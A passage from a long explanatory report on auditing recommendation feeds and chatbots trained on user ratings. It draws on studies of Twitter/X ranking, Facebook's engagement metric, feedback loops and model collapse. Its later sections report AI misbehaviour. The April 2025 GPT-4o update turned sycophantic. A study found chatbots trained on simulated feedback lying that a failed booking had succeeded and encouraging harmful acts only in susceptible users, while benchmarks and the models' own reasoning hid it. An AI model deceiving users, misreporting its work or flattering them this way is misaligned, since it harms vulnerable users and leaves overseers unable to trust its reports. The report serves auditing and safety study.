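Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, ran a version of this check on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which recorded the first ten posts Twitter's ranking chose for each person and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed.

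Participants then answered questions about all of these posts in random order. They judged the author's emotions and politics, reported their own feelings, and said whether they wanted to see posts like that one on Twitter. The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in the post | +0.47 |
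| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Strength of the post's political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Users in the study slightly preferred the ranked posts to the chronological ones overall, but they liked the ranked political posts less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed, so the feed that kept them there longer was the one whose political posts they said they liked less.

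Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and one of them failed. They expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought people would otherwise stop coming back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 posts as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and made readers happier.

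But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people more that agrees with them. By contrast, Milli and colleagues discuss an earlier Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from a user's own racial or religious group. Perhaps the results differ because people who favour their own political side do so on reflection as well as on impulse.

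A small change to the method avoided much of the problem. Many posts had the same score, and the original version broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostile posts became much less common and users saw no more posts from their own side than before.

These re-ranking results come from an exploratory analysis of a very small pool of posts. Twitter's engagement model had picked about half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The main comparison is better supported, because GPT-4 labelled the posts separately and gave similar results for their content.

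### Declared values and replies on X

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feed with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 and compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dominance, with the values that a language model detected in posts. They examined which posts from followed accounts the "For You" feed tended to promote.

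The results are rank correlations with the person's declared values, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order.

| Compared with declared values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

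People had chosen accounts that suited their values fairly well, but the ranking favoured the less suitable posts from those accounts. It promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. A second study by the same team confirmed the gap between the parties, but its figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04), so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

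Replies are the only action in the table that didn't clearly match people's values. They made up 6.8% of interactions, but the formula gave them a large weight. Epstein and colleagues put it at up to 27 times the weight of a like in the 2023 code, half the ratio implied by Jeff Allen's interpretation. Even at 27, 7 replies would add 189 points to a score and 93 likes would add 93, so replies could account for two-thirds of the total despite being the rarest of these actions.

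Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the ranking then shows them more such posts. They say this explanation still needs a causal test. It also needs more data, because their records of personal engagement cover only 961 interactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those interactions were replies, the figures for replies are based on only about 65 replies.

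Stanford HAI's coverage, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes further than the paper by reporting that people respond more readily to posts they object to than to posts that suit them. The likes and reposts in the study show the opposite.

The participants didn't notice the mismatch. When asked which values the feed promoted, they described values that correlated slightly with their own (0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans). An auditor who only asks people whether their feed suits them could therefore miss a problem that comparing individual posts would reveal.

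X did not reply to 404 Media's request for comment. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 18 August 2026 that the preference for replies "is no longer true". He said that in the previous month the company had given predicted replies 15 times as much weight on friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study's data are from 2024, too early to test his claims, and outsiders can't verify the size of the drop from his post. But he also called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, which supports the researchers' explanation.

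In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants decide how much weight each value should get in their feed. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", much the same risk that Milli and colleagues found on Twitter.

### Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction

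A company that knows about this gap may look for behaviour that is closer to what people value. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family over videos and articles that people consumed passively. Mark Zuckerberg said this would be better for users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook used a count of "meaningful social interactions" as its proxy for well-being.

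According to internal Facebook documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Before adjustments for how closely people were connected, a photograph of a new baby with 40 likes would earn 40 points, and a post that provoked two long insults would earn 60. A long comment takes more effort than a like, but the points didn't depend on whether either person valued the conversation.

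That year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the site's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

Facebook's own researchers later warned internally that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, the Journal reported. A 2019 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. In 2020, the company compared posts' reach with survey answers about whether they were good for the world and whether they were bad for it. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, did worse than average on both questions.

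That last analysis comes close to comparing what people do with what they say they value, and it shows that the most widely seen posts were not the ones people thought most worthwhile. It doesn't show that the 2018 formula caused this, because posts that attracted clicks under the old formula may have had the same faults. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' meeting said they also rank political and health content differently.

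Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure, so the number of comments can rise a lot before anyone can tell whether users are better off.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers, because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. A reader who asks for more foreign news in a survey doesn't have to spend any time reading it. They may be describing the person they would like to be, or saying what they think the researcher wants to hear. By contrast, someone who spends half an hour on a long article could have used that time for something else.

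Some field experiments have found gains from rankings that learn from behaviour. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* describes an experiment in which a large online retailer randomly showed some customers personalised rankings and others a list of bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search and buy more. The researchers estimate that it made customers substantially better off, even though the retailer's algorithm also gave some weight to profit.

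Wan, Kumar and Li (2020), in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, measured a gain from product recommendations of $56,631, or 3.8% of sales. The retailer received two-thirds of this as extra revenue, and customers gained the other third, about $19,000, by finding lower prices. Customers also made fewer searches and viewed fewer category pages.

These results may not fully apply to a social media feed. The first study infers customers' benefit from what they searched for and bought, so it can't test whether they regretted their purchases. That inference is more reliable in a shop, where people pay for each item, than in a feed where the next video starts by itself. The lower prices in the second study are harder to dispute as a benefit, but a feed has no equivalent.

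Users don't always favour gentler content in surveys. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), users often prefer "sensitive" content, a category that includes nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics, and reducing it often lowers retention. Platforms that asked users directly what they wanted to see had mixed results. Even perfect agreement between clicks and survey answers won't show an auditor whether the content harms people other than the user.

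An answer that describes an ideal can still be useful. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the ones based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more, but the ones based on their ideal preferences left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This suggests that aspirational answers can predict outcomes that enjoyment doesn't, though a long holdback would be stronger evidence, because people who say they would return may not.

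The dispute is also less stark than it looks because some behaviour is deliberate. On X, people followed accounts and shared posts that matched their declared values. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that high-intent actions, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, tend to do more for retention than other engagement. The platforms also said that longer comments tend to do more for retention than shorter ones, but an angry reply can be long too, so effort alone is a poor sign of approval.

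An auditor can look for choices people make in advance. The news app might ask readers on Sunday which subjects they want at the top of their screens that week. Unlike survey answers, these choices would affect what readers see, but readers would make them before seeing that week's tempting headlines.

### Wording, non-response and selection

Small differences in wording can change survey results a great deal. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans thought the United States should "not allow" public speeches against democracy. Only 46% of a comparable group said the country should "forbid" them, although the two policies are the same.

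Platforms have asked users whether a post was worth their time, whether they want more like it, and whether it is good for the world. The same user might answer these questions differently, for example by saying that a report on a famine is good for the world but that they don't want more like it, or the reverse for a silly video. A rating given in the moment, such as a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer, may reflect a reaction more than a judgement.

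The auditor should choose a question that fits the written target, then give a random half of the sample a second wording. If council reports rank above gossip under one wording and below it under the other, the survey doesn't show which readers value more. Comparing two feeds with the same question, as Milli and colleagues did, is safer than relying on one feed's approval level, because a wording that makes everyone sound more positive will affect both feeds.

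Even when a survey goes to a random sample of users, the people who answer it aren't a random sample. If only 2% respond, they may be the most devoted users or the most annoyed. The service has records of what everyone clicked, so the auditor can check whether people who answered behave like those who didn't, and give more weight to answers from under-represented groups. The weighting won't correct for differences that don't show up in the records.

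A less obvious error comes from studying only items that the ranking selected. Suppose half the stories in a catalogue are clickable, half are valuable, and the two qualities are unrelated. If an app shows every story with at least one of these qualities, a third of the stories shown will be both clickable and valuable, a third only clickable, and a third only valuable. Half of the clickable stories shown are then valuable, compared with all of the unclickable ones, because the app shows an unclickable story only if it is valuable.

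An auditor who looked only at stories users saw in a ranked feed would see a strong conflict between clicks and value, even though the whole catalogue has none. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this selection makes it hard to judge how quality relates to engagement. The service can avoid the problem by also showing some users a few stories picked at random from the whole catalogue and asking about those.

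## Check whether the system is shaping the data it learns from

People can only click on what a service shows them, so a recommender that learns from clicks learns partly from the effects of its earlier recommendations. Its records can show interest in a subject falling when people's tastes haven't changed. To check for this, the auditor compares the usual records with people's responses to items the service picked at random.

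### How a small disadvantage grows

Suppose the news app divides 11,000 places a week between match reports and celebrity gossip, in proportion to the previous week's clicks. As in the invented survey, readers open 25% of the match reports they see and 30% of the gossip, although more readers say they want extra match reports than extra gossip.

| Week | Places for match reports | Clicks on them | Places for gossip | Clicks on it | Total clicks |
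|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 1,375 | 5,500 | 1,650 | 3,025 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 3,050 |
| 3 | 4,508 | 1,127 | 6,492 | 1,948 | 3,075 |

Match reports get fewer clicks in the first week, so the app predicts less interest in them and gives them 500 fewer places. They then collect fewer clicks in the second week, and the app cuts their places again. After 26 weekly updates, they have less than 1% of the places. Readers still open a quarter of the match reports they see, but total clicks have risen every week, so a team that watches only clicks will think the app is improving.

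The app's mistake is to count clicks without dividing by the number of times it showed each kind of story. Dividing would give 25% for match reports every week. But a system that divides correctly can still go wrong if it stops collecting data. A new gardening column that 10% of readers would open has a 12% chance of getting no clicks in its first 20 showings. If the app then drops the column, its estimate of zero interest will never change. If an unpopular column gets many early clicks by chance, the app will keep showing it, and the extra data will soon correct the estimate. The system therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. Rare signals are especially vulnerable to lasting underestimates because they start with so little data.

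Recommendations can also change how people respond. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor et al., 2025) compared Netflix users who had been recommended a title with average users who hadn't. It estimated that existing tastes explained about 51% of the difference in their chances of watching it. The recommendation itself explained the rest, mostly because Netflix had chosen people on whom it would have a large effect. Attributing the whole difference to taste would make taste look about twice as important as it was.

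*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on the film site MovieLens in which recommendations also changed people's beliefs about films. Dividing clicks by showings can't remove that influence.

### Do people's choices become more alike?

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) ran an early study of what happens over many rounds, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, each of whom chose one item per round while ten new items arrived. They compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had perfect information about how much each user would value every item. In one version, the recommenders learned once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they retrained in each of the last 90 rounds on everything users had chosen so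 far.

The researchers paired each user with the user most similar to them and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people choose ten items each and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers compared each pair's overlap with what it would have been under the ideal recommender.

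After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap rose above the ideal level for all four common recommenders and kept growing without a matching gain in utility. The users who did worst relative to the ideal generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour.

Field data don't show a consistent pattern. In the Spotify podcast experiment, which covered 852,937 users over two weeks in 2019, Holtz and colleagues estimated that variety fell by 11.5% for the average listener but rose by 6% across all listeners. The figure for individual variety covers only people who played a podcast, so it may partly reflect a change in who listened. Holtz and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which individual variety held steady or rose while overall variety fell. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, personalised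 recommendations led to more varied sales across the site than recommendations based on popularity, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems*.

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that engagement would fall by 4% and viewing would become less varied if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, an older method and one of the four in the simulations. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, but their model's predictions matched the results of a randomised experiment fairly well.

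These studies show that personalisation doesn't always make people more alike, but they compare different recommendations, not the same recommender with and without retraining on its own results. Spotify, for example, chose all the podcasts before its test began and didn't update them. Netflix's current system also includes some random exploration, which should weaken the loop. So the simulations' main claim, that repeated retraining causes the problem, remains largely untested on real services. The loop of angry replies that Epstein and colleagues proposed for X also needs a causal test.

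### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform tested the campaign on a random 10% of its users from 29 April to 6 May. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its ranking formula added a small bonus to the reminders' scores until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 from the comparison group.

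| Outcome | Change in campaign week | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Between +3.6% and +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1% for six weeks, then no detectable change |
| Live-stream viewing | No detectable change | No detectable change |

These figures are averages over everyone in the campaign group, but only 18.5% of that group saw a reminder, against 2.3% of the comparison group. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, the extra 16.2% of people who saw one must account for the whole increase. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's late-night use rose by 93%, which is a large effect for one video of under 30 seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

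The paper's proposed explanation is forced exploration. The recommender had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether those users liked them. The reminders gave it new responses to learn from, and later updates made the feed more appealing.

Several results support this. The effect outlasted the bonus. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9% and the share going to books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

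Users watched more of what the system recommended, but the increase was spread across almost all categories and had no significant link to celebrity content. If the reminders had simply worked as adverts for celebrity content, the increase should have been mainly in those related categories.

Other results fit less well. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than the share of games did. The theory predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Luo and colleagues inferred the system's learning from its recommendations and didn't examine the model itself. People who stay up later may also receive a different mix of videos for other reasons. The experiment is therefore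 strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but weaker evidence about why it did.

An auditor reviewing a similar campaign should ask for records of usage and feed contents covering at least the two months after it ends. A test that stopped with the campaign would have missed most of the period when late-night use was higher.

### How producers adapt

In a second loop, content creators notice which posts reach a large audience and make more like them, which changes what the system can recommend to anyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this could explain why experiments that alter readers' feeds find small or mixed effects on their beliefs, even if ranking does serious damage to the information available. Such experiments change too few feeds to give creators a reason to post differently.

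Clementson's article is a commentary, but an internal Facebook document, reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, provides some direct evidence about producers. According to the document, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that Facebook's 2018 ranking change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. This is one team's account of its own behaviour, though the team had little reason to invent it.

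Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*. People whose outraged tweets had attracted more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. Experiments in a simulated Twitter supported the idea that people learn this from feedback. The study did not measure the effect of a ranking formula, but ranking affects how much feedback a post can attract.

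Money can have a similar effect. For *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed researchers from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, who had found hundreds of accounts, covering 18 countries, that posted AI-generated videos of protests that never happened. The accounts had no obvious political aim, and their owners wanted enough followers to qualify for TikTok's payments or to sell the accounts. The case shows how quickly supply can follow a reward, although the reward here included cash as well as reach.

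Writers can adapt to a feed without misleading people. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a writer on disinformation describes learning to edit video, adding moving captions and giving up family evenings to make reaction videos, while refusing to write clickbait or post claims without a source. One of those videos had 788 views after more than a week. A writer who quits after results like that changes what the feed has to choose from, as does one who adapts.

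*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, into tricks that raise the platform's metric, or into both. Tricks put users off, so creators who rely on them also need enough quality to keep an audience. In the model, making tricks easier, for example by publishing the metric, can therefore raise the average quality of what users consume. This result depends on users recognising poor content and leaving, which they may not do if the content is a convincing fake.

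Some platforms already take creators into account. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a way to rank posts partly by how much a response would encourage their creators to post again. The method uses the likelihood of posting as a proxy for how much creators value the platform. Like other proxies, this one is incomplete, because it doesn't measure what they post.

To measure adaptation, an auditor can follow the same producers over time and count those who join or leave separately. Suppose 30% of posts on a service are angry in January and 40% in December. Of every 100 writers, 80 stay, and the angry share of their posts rises from 30% to 35%. The other 20, whose posts were also 30% angry, leave and are replaced by writers whose posts are 60% angry. If everyone posts equally often, the writers who stayed account for 4 points of the rise (0.8 × 5). The replacements account for the other 6 (0.2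 × 30), which advice to existing writers would not address.

### Models that learn from machine-made text

Language models learn from text that increasingly includes the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive or meaningless text. In one example, a passage about medieval architecture became a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

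Rare material can disappear by chance even if every model exactly copies the frequencies in its data. Suppose one document in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and each generation learns from only 1,000 documents written by the one before. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 mentions the disease, in which case no later model can recover it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A subject that appears in one document in ten would almost certainly survive all ten generations.

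But developers don't have to throw away the original documents. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. In the paper's mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth generation has ten times the error of the first. If each generation instead learns from all the data so far, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first. In experiments with language and image models, adding to the data also prevented collapse.

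Adding is closer to normal practice, since developers generally have no reason to delete their older text. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) reviews the research and concludes that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. However, a model can have a low average error and still get worse on rare subjects. If each generation adds as much text as the original collection contained, the original documents make up only a tenth of the data by the tenth generation. Developers should therefore keep a dated archive of human writing and test each new model on rare subjects separately, especially as training on user ratings can also reduce variety.

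### How to use a random slice

A service can break the link between past recommendations and new data by reserving a small share of places for items picked at random from everything it is willing to show. The news app might do this with one place in every 100. Clicks in those places show how readers respond to each kind of story when the ranking does not affect which stories appear.

The service also needs to record what it didn't show. For each visit, the log should list the items the system considered, each one's chance of appearing, its position if it appeared, and what the user did. Chaney and colleagues recommend that services at least keep information about the recommender alongside the behaviour it influenced. They also warn that testing new algorithms on ordinary records favours those that resemble the algorithm that produced the records.

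If the log records the chance that each item had of being shown to each reader, an analyst can correct for uneven exposure. Suppose the app has 1,000 sports fans and 1,000 other readers. Each fan has a 50% chance of being shown a match report, and each of the other readers has a 10% chance.

| Readers | Saw the report | Opened it | Clicks divided by chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fans | 500 | 200 | 200 / 0.5 = 400 |
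| 1,000 others | 100 | 10 | 10 / 0.1 = 100 |
| All 2,000 | 600 | 210 | 500 |

The raw click rate is 210/600, or 35%, but the corrected rate is 500/2,000, or 25%, which is what the click rate would be if the app showed the report to everyone. The correction fails for any group that had no chance of seeing the report, so the service needs a random slice as well as a log.

Each month, the auditor then tracks every kind of item's click rate in the random slice, its share of places in the ranked feed, and the number of new items producers make. The auditor also records how varied each person's choices are and how much choices overlap between people. A kind of item can lose share in the ranked feed for several reasons.

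| Click rate in the random slice | New items | Likely cause of the falling share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The ranking |
| Steady | Falling | Producers are leaving or changing what they make |
| Falling | Steady | Readers are less interested, or the items have got worse |

These patterns suggest where to look next but don't prove a cause. In the last case, for example, readers may have lost interest because the feed stopped showing them the subject.

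### What the slice costs and misses

Random items are usually less appealing than ranked ones. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that completely random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by 16%. If the loss is proportional, randomising 1% of recommendations would reduce engagement by about 0.16%. Netflix chose the roughly 7,000 titles in its catalogue, so the loss could be larger on a service where anyone can upload a video. Such a service should first exclude spam and anything that breaks its rules, then check separately whether those filters remove material that users value.

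A small slice gives reliable results for kinds of item but not for individual items. If the news app fills a million places a day, a 1% slice provides 10,000 random showings a day, or 300,000 over a 30-day month. An equal split among 50 kinds of story gives each kind 6,000 showings a month, enough to measure a 5% click rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Splitting the same showings among 7,000 individual stories gives each story only about 43, with about two clicks expected.

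The slice can also change the system the auditor is trying to observe. If the recommender trains on responses to random items, it may discover new interests, as the Chinese platform's recommender apparently did. This may be welcome, but it makes the ranked feed a poor record of how the system would behave without the slice. The service can leave these responses out of training, or keep a comparison group whose recommender is never trained on them.

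A month of random stories can't undo years of recommendations that have shaped a reader's habits and beliefs, and showing a story once can't reveal a taste that takes several tries to develop. The random slice still records clicks, which don't show whether people value what they open, so it needs survey questions too. It also can't include stories that nobody writes any more, so the auditor has to ask the people who stopped writing them.

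## Apply the checks to language models trained on user ratings

Like a recommender, a chatbot trained on ratings learns from people's reactions to its own output. Its developers first train a *base model* to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. Finally, in *preference training*, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score (the *reward signal*), and the developers update the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

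To build a reward signal, developers usually show people, or sometimes another AI model, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give scores that fit these choices:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer one point ahead should win 73% of the time, and an answer two points ahead should win 88%. Once the reward model fits the comparisons, it can score millions of answers that nobody has read. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, because otherwise the chatbot may learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

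Suppose the target is advice that leaves people better off. A rating given right after an answer can't reflect whether the advice worked, whether the user could manage without help next time, or whether the advice was fair to the other person in a quarrel. Training on these ratings may also make replies less candid, because candid content leaves less room for pleasant content in the same reply.

The choice of rater matters too. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the question and judges the answer. A stranger rating feedback on someone else's business plan has no stake in hearing the plan praised.

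### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

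Adding a new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while a signal based on thumbs ratings gives the candid answer 3 and the flattering one 8.

| Weight of thumbs ratings in the total | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 4.8 |
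| 40% | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Candour scores 2 points higher than flattery on the primary signal in every row, but the model learns to flatter once thumbs ratings make up more than about 29% of the total.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

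The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better thumbs ratings. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

Expert testers also tried the model by hand. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch.

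The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as OpenAI expected, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying new models early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. To check whether OpenAI kept these commitments, an auditor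 could ask for each later model's sycophancy results and for examples of launches it had stopped because testers objected.

Lambert reports that some respected people in AI suspected OpenAI of making the model flattering on purpose, but he considers the flattery an error in training and evaluation. People who train models' behaviour at several companies told him they weren't thinking about raising retention at all. Outsiders can't check those conversations, but the new mix of rewards could have made the model flattering even if everyone at OpenAI wanted honest answers.

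Lambert also asks whether the new version might have been a better assistant for most tasks and bad only for personal reflection and debate. An average rating could hide that difference, so an auditor should report results for personal advice separately from tasks such as coding.

A simple test for sycophancy is to ask the model for its opinion of the same essay twice, saying once that the user wrote it and once that a stranger did. If the model consistently praises the essay more when told the user wrote it, its opinion depends partly on the author.

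### Harm aimed at a small group

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn good ratings from users simulated by language models. Most of the experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training initially made it behave well in nearly all the situations they tested.

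In one situation, the chatbot tried to book a user's trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

The researchers then simulated therapy-like conversations in which users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while advising everyone else appropriately.

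An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Of 1,000 users, 20 are susceptible.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from susceptible users | Thumbs-up from others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 30% | 90% | 88.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

A news app that gives every reader the same layout has to trade one group's interests against another's, so a small group has little influence. A chatbot can answer each person differently. If exploiting 20 users in 1,000 raises their ratings a little, it can do so without lowering ratings from the other 980, so training favours exploiting the 20 and answering the rest normally. The company would see only a slight rise in its average rating.

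Standard tests did not detect the problem. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but they did improve the benchmark scores.
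- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

Reading the model's written reasoning wasn't a dependable check either. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being good for the user.

The biggest limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the susceptible users' feedback rules, so the experiments can't show how many people would reward harmful advice. They found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are also small and old by today's standards. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but it doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has learned it.

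The risk depends on how much information the model has about its rater. It usually has little about paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user reveals much more during a conversation, and a chatbot with memory may also have details from earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

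A random sample of 200 conversations would include only about four from a 2% group, so an auditor can instead write pairs of conversations that are identical except for signs that the user is dependent, lonely or easily led, and compare the advice. These conversations should resemble those used in training, because the benchmarks missed behaviour that appeared only in particular situations.

### Answers that become more alike

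A user who asks for a metaphor about time might give a thumbs-up to "time is a river". If 800 out of 1,000 users receive that metaphor, each may be satisfied, but none of them sees the others' answers, so even a large number of ratings contains no information about variety across users.

Preference training can reduce that variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that one cause is *typicality bias*, people's tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text. From a public set of ratings, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness score. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, with typicality measured by the probability a base model assigned to the wording. The estimated weight of typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias.

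If several answers are equally good, the model's share of each one after ideal preference training depends on its earlier share:

new share ∝ (earlier share)^(1 + α/β)

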